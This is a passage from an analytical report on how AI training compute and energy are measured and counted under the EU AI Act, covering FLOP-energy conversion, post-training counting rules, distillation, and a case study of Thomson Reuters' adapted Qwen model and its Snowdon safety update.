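The table shows the energy needed for 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP under different conditions, calculated from each chip's rated power. The last row assumes that the rest of the server adds 40% to the chips' energy, as in the company's case, and that the building adds another 50%.

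| Conditions | FLOP per kilowatt-hour | Energy for 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 2.0 × 10^18 | 16 MWh |
| H100, 16-bit, 20% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^18 | 32 MWh |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 4.1 × 10^18 | 8 MWh |
| A100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^18 | 29 MWh |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, metered at the building | 1.0 × 10^18 | 34 MWh |

A reading of about 33 MWh could therefore come from a run on H100s at 20% utilisation, metered at the chips, or from one at 40% utilisation, metered at the building. The second run would have performed about twice as many operations as the first.

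Better information about buildings would reduce this ambiguity. According to Eunews' *The EU has set out a plan to limit the environmental impact* (2026), the European Commission has proposed an electronic label for data centres above 500 kilowatts that would show their power usage effectiveness (PUE). The first labels should appear in 2027. A regulator could use them to estimate server energy from a building's total, but only roughly, because cooling needs vary with the weather and the load. The label would apply only in the EU, and Erben and colleagues estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

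### Waiting for memory and for other chips

Energy per operation departs most from a fixed rate when a model generates text. To produce one token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory but performs only about two operations with each. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format occupies 16 billion bytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. In that time the chip performs 16 billion operations, about 0.3% of its peak. Even if it drew only half its rated power, each operation would take about 60 times as much energy as in training at 40% utilisation.

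Developers avoid most of this waste by generating many answers at once, so that the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. With 64 answers, utilisation could rise to about a fifth, though reading the stored text of each answer also slows the chip down. In ordinary training, the model processes thousands of tokens in one pass, so memory is less of a limit. A reinforcement learning run therefore has at least two conversion rates, one for generating rollouts and another for training on them, and a single meter reading does not show how much energy each phase used. The legal rule determines whether the operations in the rollouts count at all.

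Operations per joule can change even when the chip and the work stay the same. Sharma and colleagues cut GPU energy per token by 28% by lowering the clock speed. This should not have changed the number of operations per token, so operations per joule rose by 39%. A developer who applied the rate measured at full clock speed to the slower run would report too little compute. The true figure would be 39% higher, which is outside the Commission's margin.

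Communication between chips has a larger effect. In the Llama 2 results that Tschand and colleagues report, the largest system used about 4.5 times as many chip-hours as the smallest and 3.8 times as much energy, so its energy per chip-hour was only about 15% lower. If both systems performed the same number of operations, utilisation was 78% lower in the larger system, so each chip did far less work per hour while drawing nearly as much power. However, the larger system may have needed more training examples to reach the target, in which case some of the extra energy went into additional operations.

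Energy is a much better guide to operations on a single machine with fixed settings. Wang and colleagues found that energy use follows the number of tokens under these conditions. For a given model, the number of operations is also roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so energy can be converted into operations using a rate specific to each machine.

A developer who has lost the token count can use this regularity to estimate it. Suppose the accounting company repeats its job for 96 seconds with the same model, data and settings, and the server processes 2 million tokens using 0.12 kilowatt-hours, or 0.216 joules per token. Dividing the original 43.2 million joules by this figure gives 200 million tokens, and the architecture-based formula then gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The company does not need to know the chip's peak speed, utilisation or average power, but it needs to still have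 the machine, be able to reproduce the job, and run the sample long enough for the power sensor to be reliable.

### From operations back to energy

The AI Act allows the reverse conversion, from compute to energy. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to include in their technical documentation the computational resources used for training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a provider who does not know the energy consumption may base it on information about the computational resources.

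Providers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use its *Model Documentation Form* to record training energy in MWh and, for the EU's AI Office, training compute in FLOP, each to at least two significant figures. The AI Office can also request the days of chip time for each type of chip. National authorities can request the same energy figure but only the order of magnitude of the compute. If an authority also knew which chips the provider used, it could use the energy figure to narrow down the compute further.

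The form's example of chip time is 400,000 days on A100s and 200,000 on H100s. At their rated power, the A100s would use 3,840 MWh and the H100s 3,360 MWh, for a total of 7,200 MWh, excluding servers and cooling. At 40% utilisation, the A100s would perform 4.3 × 10^24 operations and the H100s 6.8 × 10^24. Chips draw power for as long as they run, so the provider can calculate energy from chip time without knowing utilisation, which makes chip time a better starting point than the final FLOP figure.

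Rounding can add further error because the form requires only one significant figure for chip time. A provider could round 149,000 days down to 100,000, and anyone who calculated energy or compute from the rounded number would get a total about a third too low.

A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if a compute or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, as long as it discloses what type of information is missing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the European Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission held that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate.

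The exemption looks wider than it needs to be. A provider who rents chips normally knows their type and the hours billed, and can estimate energy by multiplying those hours by the chips' rated power, even if the cloud company doesn't disclose its electricity use. The estimate would be rough, but Annex XI allows estimates. A provider who paid another company to do part of the training, and never learned which chips it used, would have a better case for leaving the field blank.

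Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, closed her inquiry in October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to meet the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Detailed rules are still missing. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the standards the Commission requested have not arrived. The Commission has ordered a study on how to measure AI energy use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission considers data on computational resources, electricity and hardware necessary for a complete picture.

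### Records that make a cross-check possible

An energy figure calculated from compute cannot be used to check the compute figure. If a provider understates its chip-hours and multiplies them by the rated power, it will understate the energy by the same proportion, and the two numbers will still agree. A regulator therefore has to know whether the energy figure came from a meter. The AI Office can find this out from the description of methods requested on the form.

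The regulator can make a third estimate of compute from metered energy, alongside the two standard ones. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring chip-hours from the energy and then applying the hardware-based formula. Because the two standard methods can differ by as much as a factor of two when everyone is honest, Erben and colleagues consider only a discrepancy of more than tenfold between a provider's estimates to be evidence of non-compliance. An energy conversion that is uncertain by a factor of two or three is too imprecise for a report with a 30% margin, but it is precise enough to expose an error of more than tenfold.

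For a closer check, the provider would need to keep these records with the electricity data:

- the chip-hours for each type of chip, and the start and end times of the job;
- the number format and the clock speed;
- the tokens processed per second, with separate figures for training and for generating rollouts;
- the position of the meter, and the share of its reading that went to cooling, the rest of the server and other jobs.

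Suppose a provider reports 10,000 H100-hours, and the meters on its servers show 23 MWh for the same period. That is an average of 2.3 kilowatts per chip, but an H100 and its share of a server should draw about 1 kilowatt at most, if the rest of the server adds 40% to the chip's own draw. Either the provider left out more than half the chip-hours, or other jobs were running on the same servers. This comparison avoids the most uncertain part of the conversion because it uses neither utilisation nor peak speed. It could not reveal a false utilisation figure, which the regulator would have to check against the tokens processed per second.

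The check is only as reliable as the source of the readings. Erben and colleagues point out that comparing a provider's own numbers cannot expose false numbers that are consistent with each other. A cloud company can supply independent chip-hours from its billing records, and Heim and colleagues suggest that it could also record the environmental impact of customers' computing. If those records included metered energy for each job, a regulator could compare both figures with the developer's report. But the cloud company may belong to the same corporate group as the developer, and a developer could split a large run among several cloud companies to hide it.

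## How post-training compute is counted

A developer that knows exactly how many operations its chips performed still has to decide which operations count as training. Almost all of them do in pre-training, but post-training also involves generating practice answers, grading them and running other models to supply examples. Two honest developers could therefore report totals that differ several-fold for the same work.

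### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways in the annex to its guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To test whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider calculates a cumulative total that, as a general rule, includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This rule follows recital 111 of the AI Act, which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

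Synthetic data consists of training examples written by a model. The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate them, unless the data is public. Discarded samples also count, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best ones. When a developer merges models or starts from an existing model's parameters, the compute that produced those parameters counts as well.

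The provider may leave out the compute used for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts to generate data;
- training the parent models used in distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs;
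- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- recomputing activations to save memory.

Activations are the intermediate results of a model's calculation, which the computer needs again when it works backwards to find how to adjust the parameters. If they do not fit in memory, the computer can discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward calculation adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. Metered electricity use includes the energy for this extra third, but the legal compute total can leave out the repeated operations. A developer who uses the hardware-based formula therefore has to calculate utilisation from the tokens processed, not from all the arithmetic the chips performed.

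### Narrower and broader rules

Erben and colleagues propose a shorter test. An operation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating synthetic data usually fails this test because another developer could reuse the data. They also argue that auditors would struggle to find synthetic text in a dataset or to tell which model wrote it. In their view, a company that generates its own data should not report more compute than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting synthetic data generation.

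Erben and colleagues built their rules on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. The Forum's *Issue Brief* treats training compute as a useful proxy until thresholds based more directly on capabilities are ready. Erben and colleagues agree with much of its technical advice and use the same basic categories of pre-training and post-training, but they found that the brief did not fully address the word "cumulative" in the AI Act.

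Some academic researchers want to go further and count all the compute used upstream in a project, including the training of teacher models. They argue that if any activity is excluded, developers can shift compute into it to avoid having it counted. But for a complete count, a developer needs records of work done long before the final run, some of it by other companies.

The choice of counting rule can change a merged model's total tenfold. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the European Commission's rule, the total is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because combining models adds less capability than the summed compute suggests. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they knew of no evidence that anyone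 had.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter per token, as pre-training does, and every set of rules counts them. The token count has to include the questions as well as the answers because the model processes both, even though developers often calculate the loss on the answers alone.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that each example of about 1,000 tokens took 2.43 × 10^15 FLOP. Meta reported about 9,000 training steps, and they assume 16,000 examples per step, based on the pre-training settings. The total is then 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the pre-training compute. With 1,600 examples per step, the share would be 0.1%.

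LoRA takes four operations per token for each frozen parameter, two forwards and two backwards, instead of six. In the formula that Erben and colleagues give for partly frozen models,

C ≈ (4 × P_all + 2 × P_trained) × D

P_all is the total number of parameters, P_trained the number that change and D the number of training tokens. If the accounting company added LoRA matrices with 80 million parameters to its 8-billion-parameter model and trained on 200 million tokens, it would use 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 9.6 × 10^18 for full fine-tuning. Training 1% of the parameters therefore uses about a third fewer operations than full fine-tuning. If a company mistakenly applied the standard formula to its LoRA run, it would report 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the true figure would fall just outside the Commission's 30% margin.

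The saving can be larger if the developer adds matrices only to the model's last layers. The computer then does not carry the error back through the earlier layers, which need only the two forward operations.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To limit how far the model drifts, DPO compares it with a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. Each token in either answer takes six operations per parameter in the trained model and two in the reference model, for a total of eight.

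Erben and colleagues apply this to Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. DPO on 150 million tokens took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model. They cite a rise in the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, which they call marginal. They also warn that methods using this little compute can considerably strengthen particular capabilities that matter for systemic risk.

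DPO requires graded answers before it can begin. In the Tülu recipe, a pool of outside models and the reference model write the answers, and another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, grades them. Erben and colleagues exclude this work because the graded answers are reusable. The European Commission's cumulative total would include the compute used to generate the answers, even those never used in a training pair, if the data stayed private. A developer that buys answers from a closed service may find this compute hard to calculate, because it knows how many tokens it received but not how many parameters the model used to produce them.

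### Reinforcement learning

Generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the model take different numbers of operations. For a model with P parameters, the total is approximately

C ≈ 2 × P × G + S + 6 × P × K

where G is the number of tokens generated, S the operations used for scoring and K the number of tokens used for updates. For a mixture-of-experts model, P again means the active parameters. If the model trains once on every token it generates, the first and last terms add up to eight operations per parameter per token.

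Developers often discard many rollouts, for example when the model answers a question correctly every time and so has nothing to learn from it. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model generates 1 billion tokens and trains on a quarter of them. Generation takes 1.6 × 10^19 operations and the updates take 1.2 × 10^19. The European Commission counts both, for a total of 2.8 × 10^19 before the compute for scoring is added. Erben and colleagues count rollouts because rollouts depend on the model's current state, but they exclude outputs that are never used in an update. They would therefore count only a quarter of the generation, for a total of 1.6 × 10^19.

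It is less clear what the provider of a model without systemic risk should report. The total it reports covers compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The rollouts arguably qualify, because the model would have nothing to learn from without them. But the European Commission discusses generated data only under the cumulative total, so a provider could reasonably report just the 1.2 × 10^19.

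AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took 10^11, so counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Scoring can take almost no compute, as when a short program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or it can be the largest part of the total. A language model judge uses about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. If a judge with 80 billion parameters read all 1 billion tokens in the earlier example, it would use 1.6 × 10^20 operations, almost six times as many as the rollouts and updates together.

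The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not say whether running them counts. Scores from reward models and other judges help determine what the model learns, so under the general rule the provider should probably count the compute used to produce them. Erben and colleagues would count running a frozen judge when its output is specific to the model being trained.

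Token counts are also harder to define when a model learns to use tools. The model may search a database, then read and summarise the documents it finds. All of that text takes compute to process, even though the model wrote little of it. A developer who counted only the tokens in the model's answers would miss much of the compute. Chip-hours include it, so the hardware-based formula is useful here if the developer can measure utilisation.

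### Synthetic data

Counting the compute used to generate training data can change the total more than the choice of training method does. Suppose a developer uses an 8-billion-parameter model to write 10 billion tokens, then trains another model of the same size on the best 1 billion. Generation takes 1.6 × 10^20 operations and training takes 4.8 × 10^19. The European Commission's cumulative total includes both, about 2.1 × 10^20 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the training, which is less than a quarter of that total.

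The developer might also reduce the official total by publishing the data. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This reasoning makes sense for a company that finds the data online, but the exclusion also seems to cover the company that generated it. It is unclear whether publishing the selected 1 billion tokens would be enough, since the other 9 billion would remain private.

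It could also be hard to distinguish discarded samples, which count, from failed experiments in data generation, which do not. A developer that generates a large batch and keeps only the small part that is useful has to count the samples it discards, but it would not have to count them if it had kept nothing, because the whole batch would then be a failed experiment. This gives the developer a small incentive to throw away the useful part and start again.

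The table compares the two most detailed sets of rules. Operation counts are per parameter of the model doing the work, per token.

| Work | Operations | European Commission, cumulative total | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 6 | Counts | Counts |
| LoRA | About 4 | Counts | Counts |
| DPO, including the reference model | 8 | Counts | Counts |
| Rollouts used for updates | 2 | Counts | Counts |
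| Discarded rollouts | 2 | Counts | Excluded |
| Running a judge on rollouts | 2 | Probably counts | Counts |
| Training a separate reward model | 6 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating private, reusable data | 2 | Counts | Excluded |
| Generating public data | 2 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training a teacher model | 6 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Failed experiments | Varies | Excluded | Excluded |

### The dispute over distillation

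In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student may train on text the teacher generated or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student can gain abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from ordinary text. People dispute whether the student's compute total should include the teacher's training.

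Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter student trains on them. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

Counting only the student's updates gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 level for general-purpose models. The cumulative total, including the private text, is about 8.5 × 10^23, far below the threshold for systemic risk. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be 3.7 × 10^25, well above that threshold.

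The main argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that this training produced the student's abilities. Otherwise, a developer could train a very large model, keep it for internal use and sell only the student, which would fall below the threshold. Supporters of the upstream count describe an earlier Commission draft that included teacher models. The final text, published in July 2025, excludes them.

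The exclusion has practical advantages. A developer who uses a teacher through a paid service usually cannot know how much compute went into it. A total that included the teacher's compute would also be a poor guide to the student's capabilities. In the example, the student would have a higher total than its teacher, although it has a fiftieth of the parameters and would probably do worse on most tasks. If the teacher had twenty students, its training compute would be counted in all twenty totals. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of an auxiliary model's compute corresponds to the improvement it produces in another model.

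They also distinguish between the two forms of distillation. They exclude the compute used to generate text from the teacher, because that text can be reused. When the teacher supplies probabilities during the student's training, they count the operations used to run the teacher but not those used to train it.

Either rule gives a misleading figure for some student models. Most developers can calculate the figure if the teacher's compute is excluded, but excluding it removes much of the link between compute and capability that justified the threshold. The Commission can still designate a capable student model as posing systemic risk, but it would have to find that model without relying on its reported compute.

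### How large post-training has become

These disputes mattered less when post-training was small. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. A 2023 estimate found that a typical post-training improvement used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. If post-training is 1% of the total, miscounting it by a factor of three changes the total by at most about 2%, well within a 30% margin.

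Reasoning models changed this, although the size of the change is uncertain. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, is that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generated about 2 trillion tokens. That is about 3 × 10^11 operations per token, or eight for each of the roughly 37 billion parameters the model uses at a time. The estimate therefore fits a run in which the model trained once on everything it generated. Erben and colleagues took their figure of roughly 20% from the same estimate. It compares reinforcement learning compute with the base model's pre-training compute, and is equivalent to about 17% of the two combined.

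AgentWiki's *DeepSeek-R1*, an unsigned article, gives a much lower figure of about 100,000 hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. This is hard to reconcile with the higher figure. At the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 100,000 hours would yield at most 3.6 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for this kind of work, which would put the run between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.1 × 10^22 operations, at most 2.4% of the pre-training compute.

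AgentWiki is a weak source, but the comparison shows how little an outsider can establish about even a relatively well-documented reasoning model. It also shows why shares of chip-hours differ from shares of FLOP. Reinforcement learning usually has lower utilisation than pre-training, so its share of chip-hours, and probably of electricity, is larger than its share of FLOP.

OpenAI has disclosed how the reasoning compute of two of its models compares, but not the total for either. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the company said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI took this to refer only to the reasoning stage. If o1 used about as much compute for that stage as Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-R1 did, o3 would have used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the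 EU threshold, without counting pre-training. This estimate is rough because the models probably differ in size.

The growth of post-training also weakens a simplification that Erben and colleagues propose. They would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. On Epoch AI's estimate, all of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning would fall below that threshold.

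### Thomson Reuters' calculation

One of the most detailed public accounts comes from Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. The company first continued the model's pre-training on 200 billion tokens of mostly professional and general text, then applied two rounds of DPO and two of reinforcement learning.

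The report calculates the compute with the European Commission's hardware-based formula, using a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each NVIDIA B200 chip. It separately lists the 32 additional chips that ran the language models that judged the answers during reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Chips | Hours | Stated utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
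| DPO, both rounds | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning 1, training | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning 1, judges | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.8 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning 2, training | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning 2, judges | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

The judges account for about 6% of the total and 13% of the reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues assumed that the judges' chips had the same utilisation as the training chips in each round, although judging involves only reading and writing text and may use the chips quite differently. Listing the judges separately lets a regulator remove or correct their share without redoing the rest.

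The table has no entry for generating synthetic data, which made up roughly a third of the 200 billion tokens. The Commission's cumulative total includes the compute for this step if the data is private. Generating 67 billion tokens using a model with 17 billion active parameters would take about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, half a percent of the reported total. A larger model or many discarded samples would raise the figure.

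Chen and colleagues leave out the compute used to train the original model, which is a much larger omission. The cumulative total includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer starts from, but they compare only their 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP with the threshold of 10^25 when they conclude that the model does not fall under the rules for systemic risk. If Qwen's developer trained the original on 36 trillion tokens, the number used in two of the Commission's examples of smaller language models, the training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 17 billion × 36 trillion).

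The combined total would then be about 4.1 × 10^24. The model would still be below the threshold, but by a factor of 2.4 instead of 22. The original model would have needed about 94 trillion training tokens to push the total over 10^25. On these figures, Thomson Reuters' own training equals about 12% of the original compute, well below the one-third limit for downstream modifiers.

The 12% is probably far too high, because the stated utilisation for continued pre-training does not fit the number of tokens. For 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens, the architecture-based formula gives 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, while the hardware-based figure is twelve times that. Chen and colleagues mention the architecture-based formula as an independent check but do not report its result.

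The two methods would agree only if utilisation were about 7%. The stated 85% is well above the usual 20% to 60% and probably measures the share of time the chips were busy. Other causes, such as repeated passes over the data, could explain some of the gap, but repeated passes would explain all of it only if the model had processed the 200 billion tokens twelve times.

The figures for reinforcement learning may have the same problem. If utilisation during reinforcement learning was between 5% and 20%, the range Epoch AI assumes, and continued pre-training took 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, the whole project used roughly 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 10% to 25% of the reported total, and about 1% to 3% of the estimate for the original model.

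Averaging the two methods would not solve this. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures' product. For continued pre-training, this is 7.1 × 10^22, still three and a half times the architecture-based figure. Their tenfold test for non-compliance works better here because it would have flagged the calculation, and the regulator would have found that the company had apparently overreported its compute.

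The project used 87,842 chip-hours whichever utilisation figure is correct, so a meter reading could confirm the chip-hours without showing whether the chips performed 10^23 or 4.6 × 10^23 operations.

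## Safety updates and the case for exempting them

The total that Thomson Reuters reported for its model excludes the compute used to make Snowdon, the version of Qwen3.5-397B it started from. Before the continued pre-training, the company and Imperial College London had created Snowdon by changing how Qwen3.5-397B answered politically contested questions. Chen and colleagues list Snowdon's compute separately, which shows roughly how much computation such a change takes. Snowdon is a borderline example of a safety update because its developers mainly wanted balanced answers, not refusals of dangerous requests. But they used the methods developers use to produce refusals, and it is similarly unclear whether this compute should count towards a threshold meant to identify capable models.

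### Examples, training and tests

To make a safety update, a developer usually collects examples of the behaviour it wants, trains the model on them and tests the result. For refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and often include harmless requests that the model should still answer.

For Snowdon, subject experts questioned an early version of the model and corrected its answers to fit a set of written principles, the Public AI Constitution. Each training pair had a corrected answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. To get more pairs, the developers had three open models rewrite the early version's answers, then used another model to discard rewrites that were outdated, evasive or refusals. The models' rewriting and judging used compute, but the experts' editing used almost none.

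The training had two steps. First, a program compared the model's internal activations on sensitive and neutral prompts, found the direction in which they differed, and edited the parameters to remove part of that difference. It tried many versions of the edit, scoring each for unwanted answers and for how far the model's other outputs drifted from the original. The second step was one pass of DPO over the pairs.

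Testing can take very little compute. The safety suite that Chen and colleagues used has 11,167 prompts. If the model, which has 17 billion active parameters, reads and writes 1,000 tokens for each prompt, it performs about 3.8 × 10^17 operations, less than a thousandth of the total reported for Snowdon. Running the grading model adds to this, and a long automated red-teaming campaign could take far more.

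Some updates leave the original parameters unchanged. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small LoRA add-ons on synthetic texts that reflect a written constitution. The texts contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), yet the add-ons made models better at resisting jailbreaks. Subtracting a second add-on, trained on control data, strengthened the effect. A developer can train such an add-on on a base model and attach it to the post-trained version without further training. A full account of its compute would include the constitution run and the control run, since the finished add-on depends on both.

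### What the disclosed updates cost

Editing the large Snowdon model's parameters took 16 NVIDIA B200 chips about 81 minutes, and DPO took 64 chips just under three hours. Chen and colleagues put the total at 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP and 210 chip-hours. A smaller version, made from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and 49 chip-hours. The large model's total FLOP is about 0.1% of the compute they report for turning Snowdon into Thomson, and about 0.014% of the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP estimated earlier for the original Qwen model.

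These figures could be too low. Chen and colleagues assume 30% utilisation for Snowdon but 66% for the DPO stages of Thomson, and using 66% for Snowdon's DPO would roughly double its total. They also describe a search of 201 trials, but the compute table has a single entry labelled "Abliteration Trial". If that entry covers all 201 trials, each took 24 seconds for the large model and 4.5 seconds for the small one, which seems too short to generate and score a set of answers. If it covers one trial, a full search on the large model would have used about 10^22 FLOP.

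The developers also tried different DPO settings. The options they list allow 32 combinations, and running all 32 at full length would take another 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By this high estimate, the project used about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is fifty times the reported total but still less than 1% of the estimated compute for the original model.

An older comparison comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions using human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model and 5.2 × 10^21 for reinforcement learning. Together these were about 1.8% of the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP used to pre-train GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built on. The safety share was smaller than 1.8%, because the training was also meant to make the model more helpful.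 The reinforcement learning also mixed in ordinary pre-training text to limit drops in performance on standard language tests.

More recent accounts rarely make the safety share clearer. The published estimates for Llama 3.1, Tülu and DeepSeek-R1 divide post-training by method rather than purpose. Even the Thomson figures do not separate the safety examples from the mathematics, science and multilingual examples used in the same DPO run.

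### One run, several results

Energy per performance works badly for Snowdon. If each chip drew 1 kilowatt, the large model's 210 chip-hours used 210 kilowatt-hours. The table divides that energy by the change in score on each test, with the models in reasoning mode.

| Test | Original Qwen model | Snowdon | Kilowatt-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 6.2 |
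| Average of all benchmarks except the safety suite | 73.0 | 73.6 | 350 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks in a computer's command line) | 54.0 | 47.7 | −33 |
| Safety suite | 95.9 | 78.8 | −12 |

The update looks efficient in the first row and wasteful in the second, and the last two ratios are negative. A regulator interested in capability would probably choose the second row, but a point on that average has no fixed relation to a point of political neutrality. Even if it did, the regulator would not know how much risk the update removed.

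Even the small rise in the average is doubtful. The score for understanding long documents rose from 53.0 to 74.6, an odd result for a change in political values. Smaller Qwen models and the finished Thomson model scored about 74 to 75, so the original model's 53.0 may reflect a problem with that test run. The average of the other eight general benchmarks fell from 76.0 to 75.4.

Chen and colleagues conclude that general capability stayed within a point of its starting value, based on the average of 18 benchmarks that measure what the model can do under ideal prompting. Losses were larger on longer tasks. The score on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model carries out legal work using tools, fell from 70.6 to 56.3, and the score for legal research reports fell from 87.3 to 78.4. The smaller Snowdon gained two points on the Harvey benchmark but lost about four on coding. The effect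 of realignment on capability therefore varies by model and task, and a developer who tests only short questions can miss a loss.

The safety results also depend on the test. With reasoning switched off, the large model's rate of refusing unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points on one measure, but its pass rate on the broader safety suite fell from 93.6% to 78.8%. On the suite's prompts about harmful content and misuse, it fell from 90.6% to 76.2%. Snowdon passed all 450 prompts that test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests or handles them badly. The training data may explain part of this pattern, because the developers had discarded rewrites that refused to answer. An automated grader scored the suite, and Chen and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

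Lowet and Kurzeja's add-ons raise a further problem because a developer can adjust their strength while the model is running. Higher settings protect better against jailbreaks, but the model then complies with fewer harmless requests. Both scores change while the training energy stays the same, so the developer could use the setting to choose the energy per point after training.

### An exemption for risk reduction

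Counting safety updates could discourage developers from making them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) therefore proposes exempting activities that developers undertake only to reduce risks to society. Its examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks. The paper otherwise favours counting all upstream compute.

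To be exempt, an activity must have no purpose except reducing risk, and it must not make the model more capable as a side effect. A run could meet only one of these conditions, because the first concerns the developer's intention and the second concerns the result. For example, a run meant only to stop a model giving false medical advice would not qualify if it also made the model better at answering medical examination questions.

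Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line is hard to draw. They would require the developer to submit an itemised report that a regulator could audit. For each activity, the report would describe what the developer did and why, give evidence for any claim that it only reduced risk, show the calculation and state the final count. They compare this to financial accounts, where having to file a report encourages companies to check their own figures.

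Snowdon would be a difficult case for an auditor. Its stated purpose was to align the model's values with a public constitution, which some would call reducing a risk to society and others adapting a product. The 18-benchmark average supports the claim that the model did not become more capable. The model also did worse on the broad safety suite, but neither condition requires the activity to succeed in reducing risk. An exemption could reasonably cover an honest attempt that fails, since developers often have to train a model to find out whether a safety method works. The report should still include the poor result, so that nobody mistakes the exemption for evidence that the model is safer.

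### Mixed purposes and relabelling

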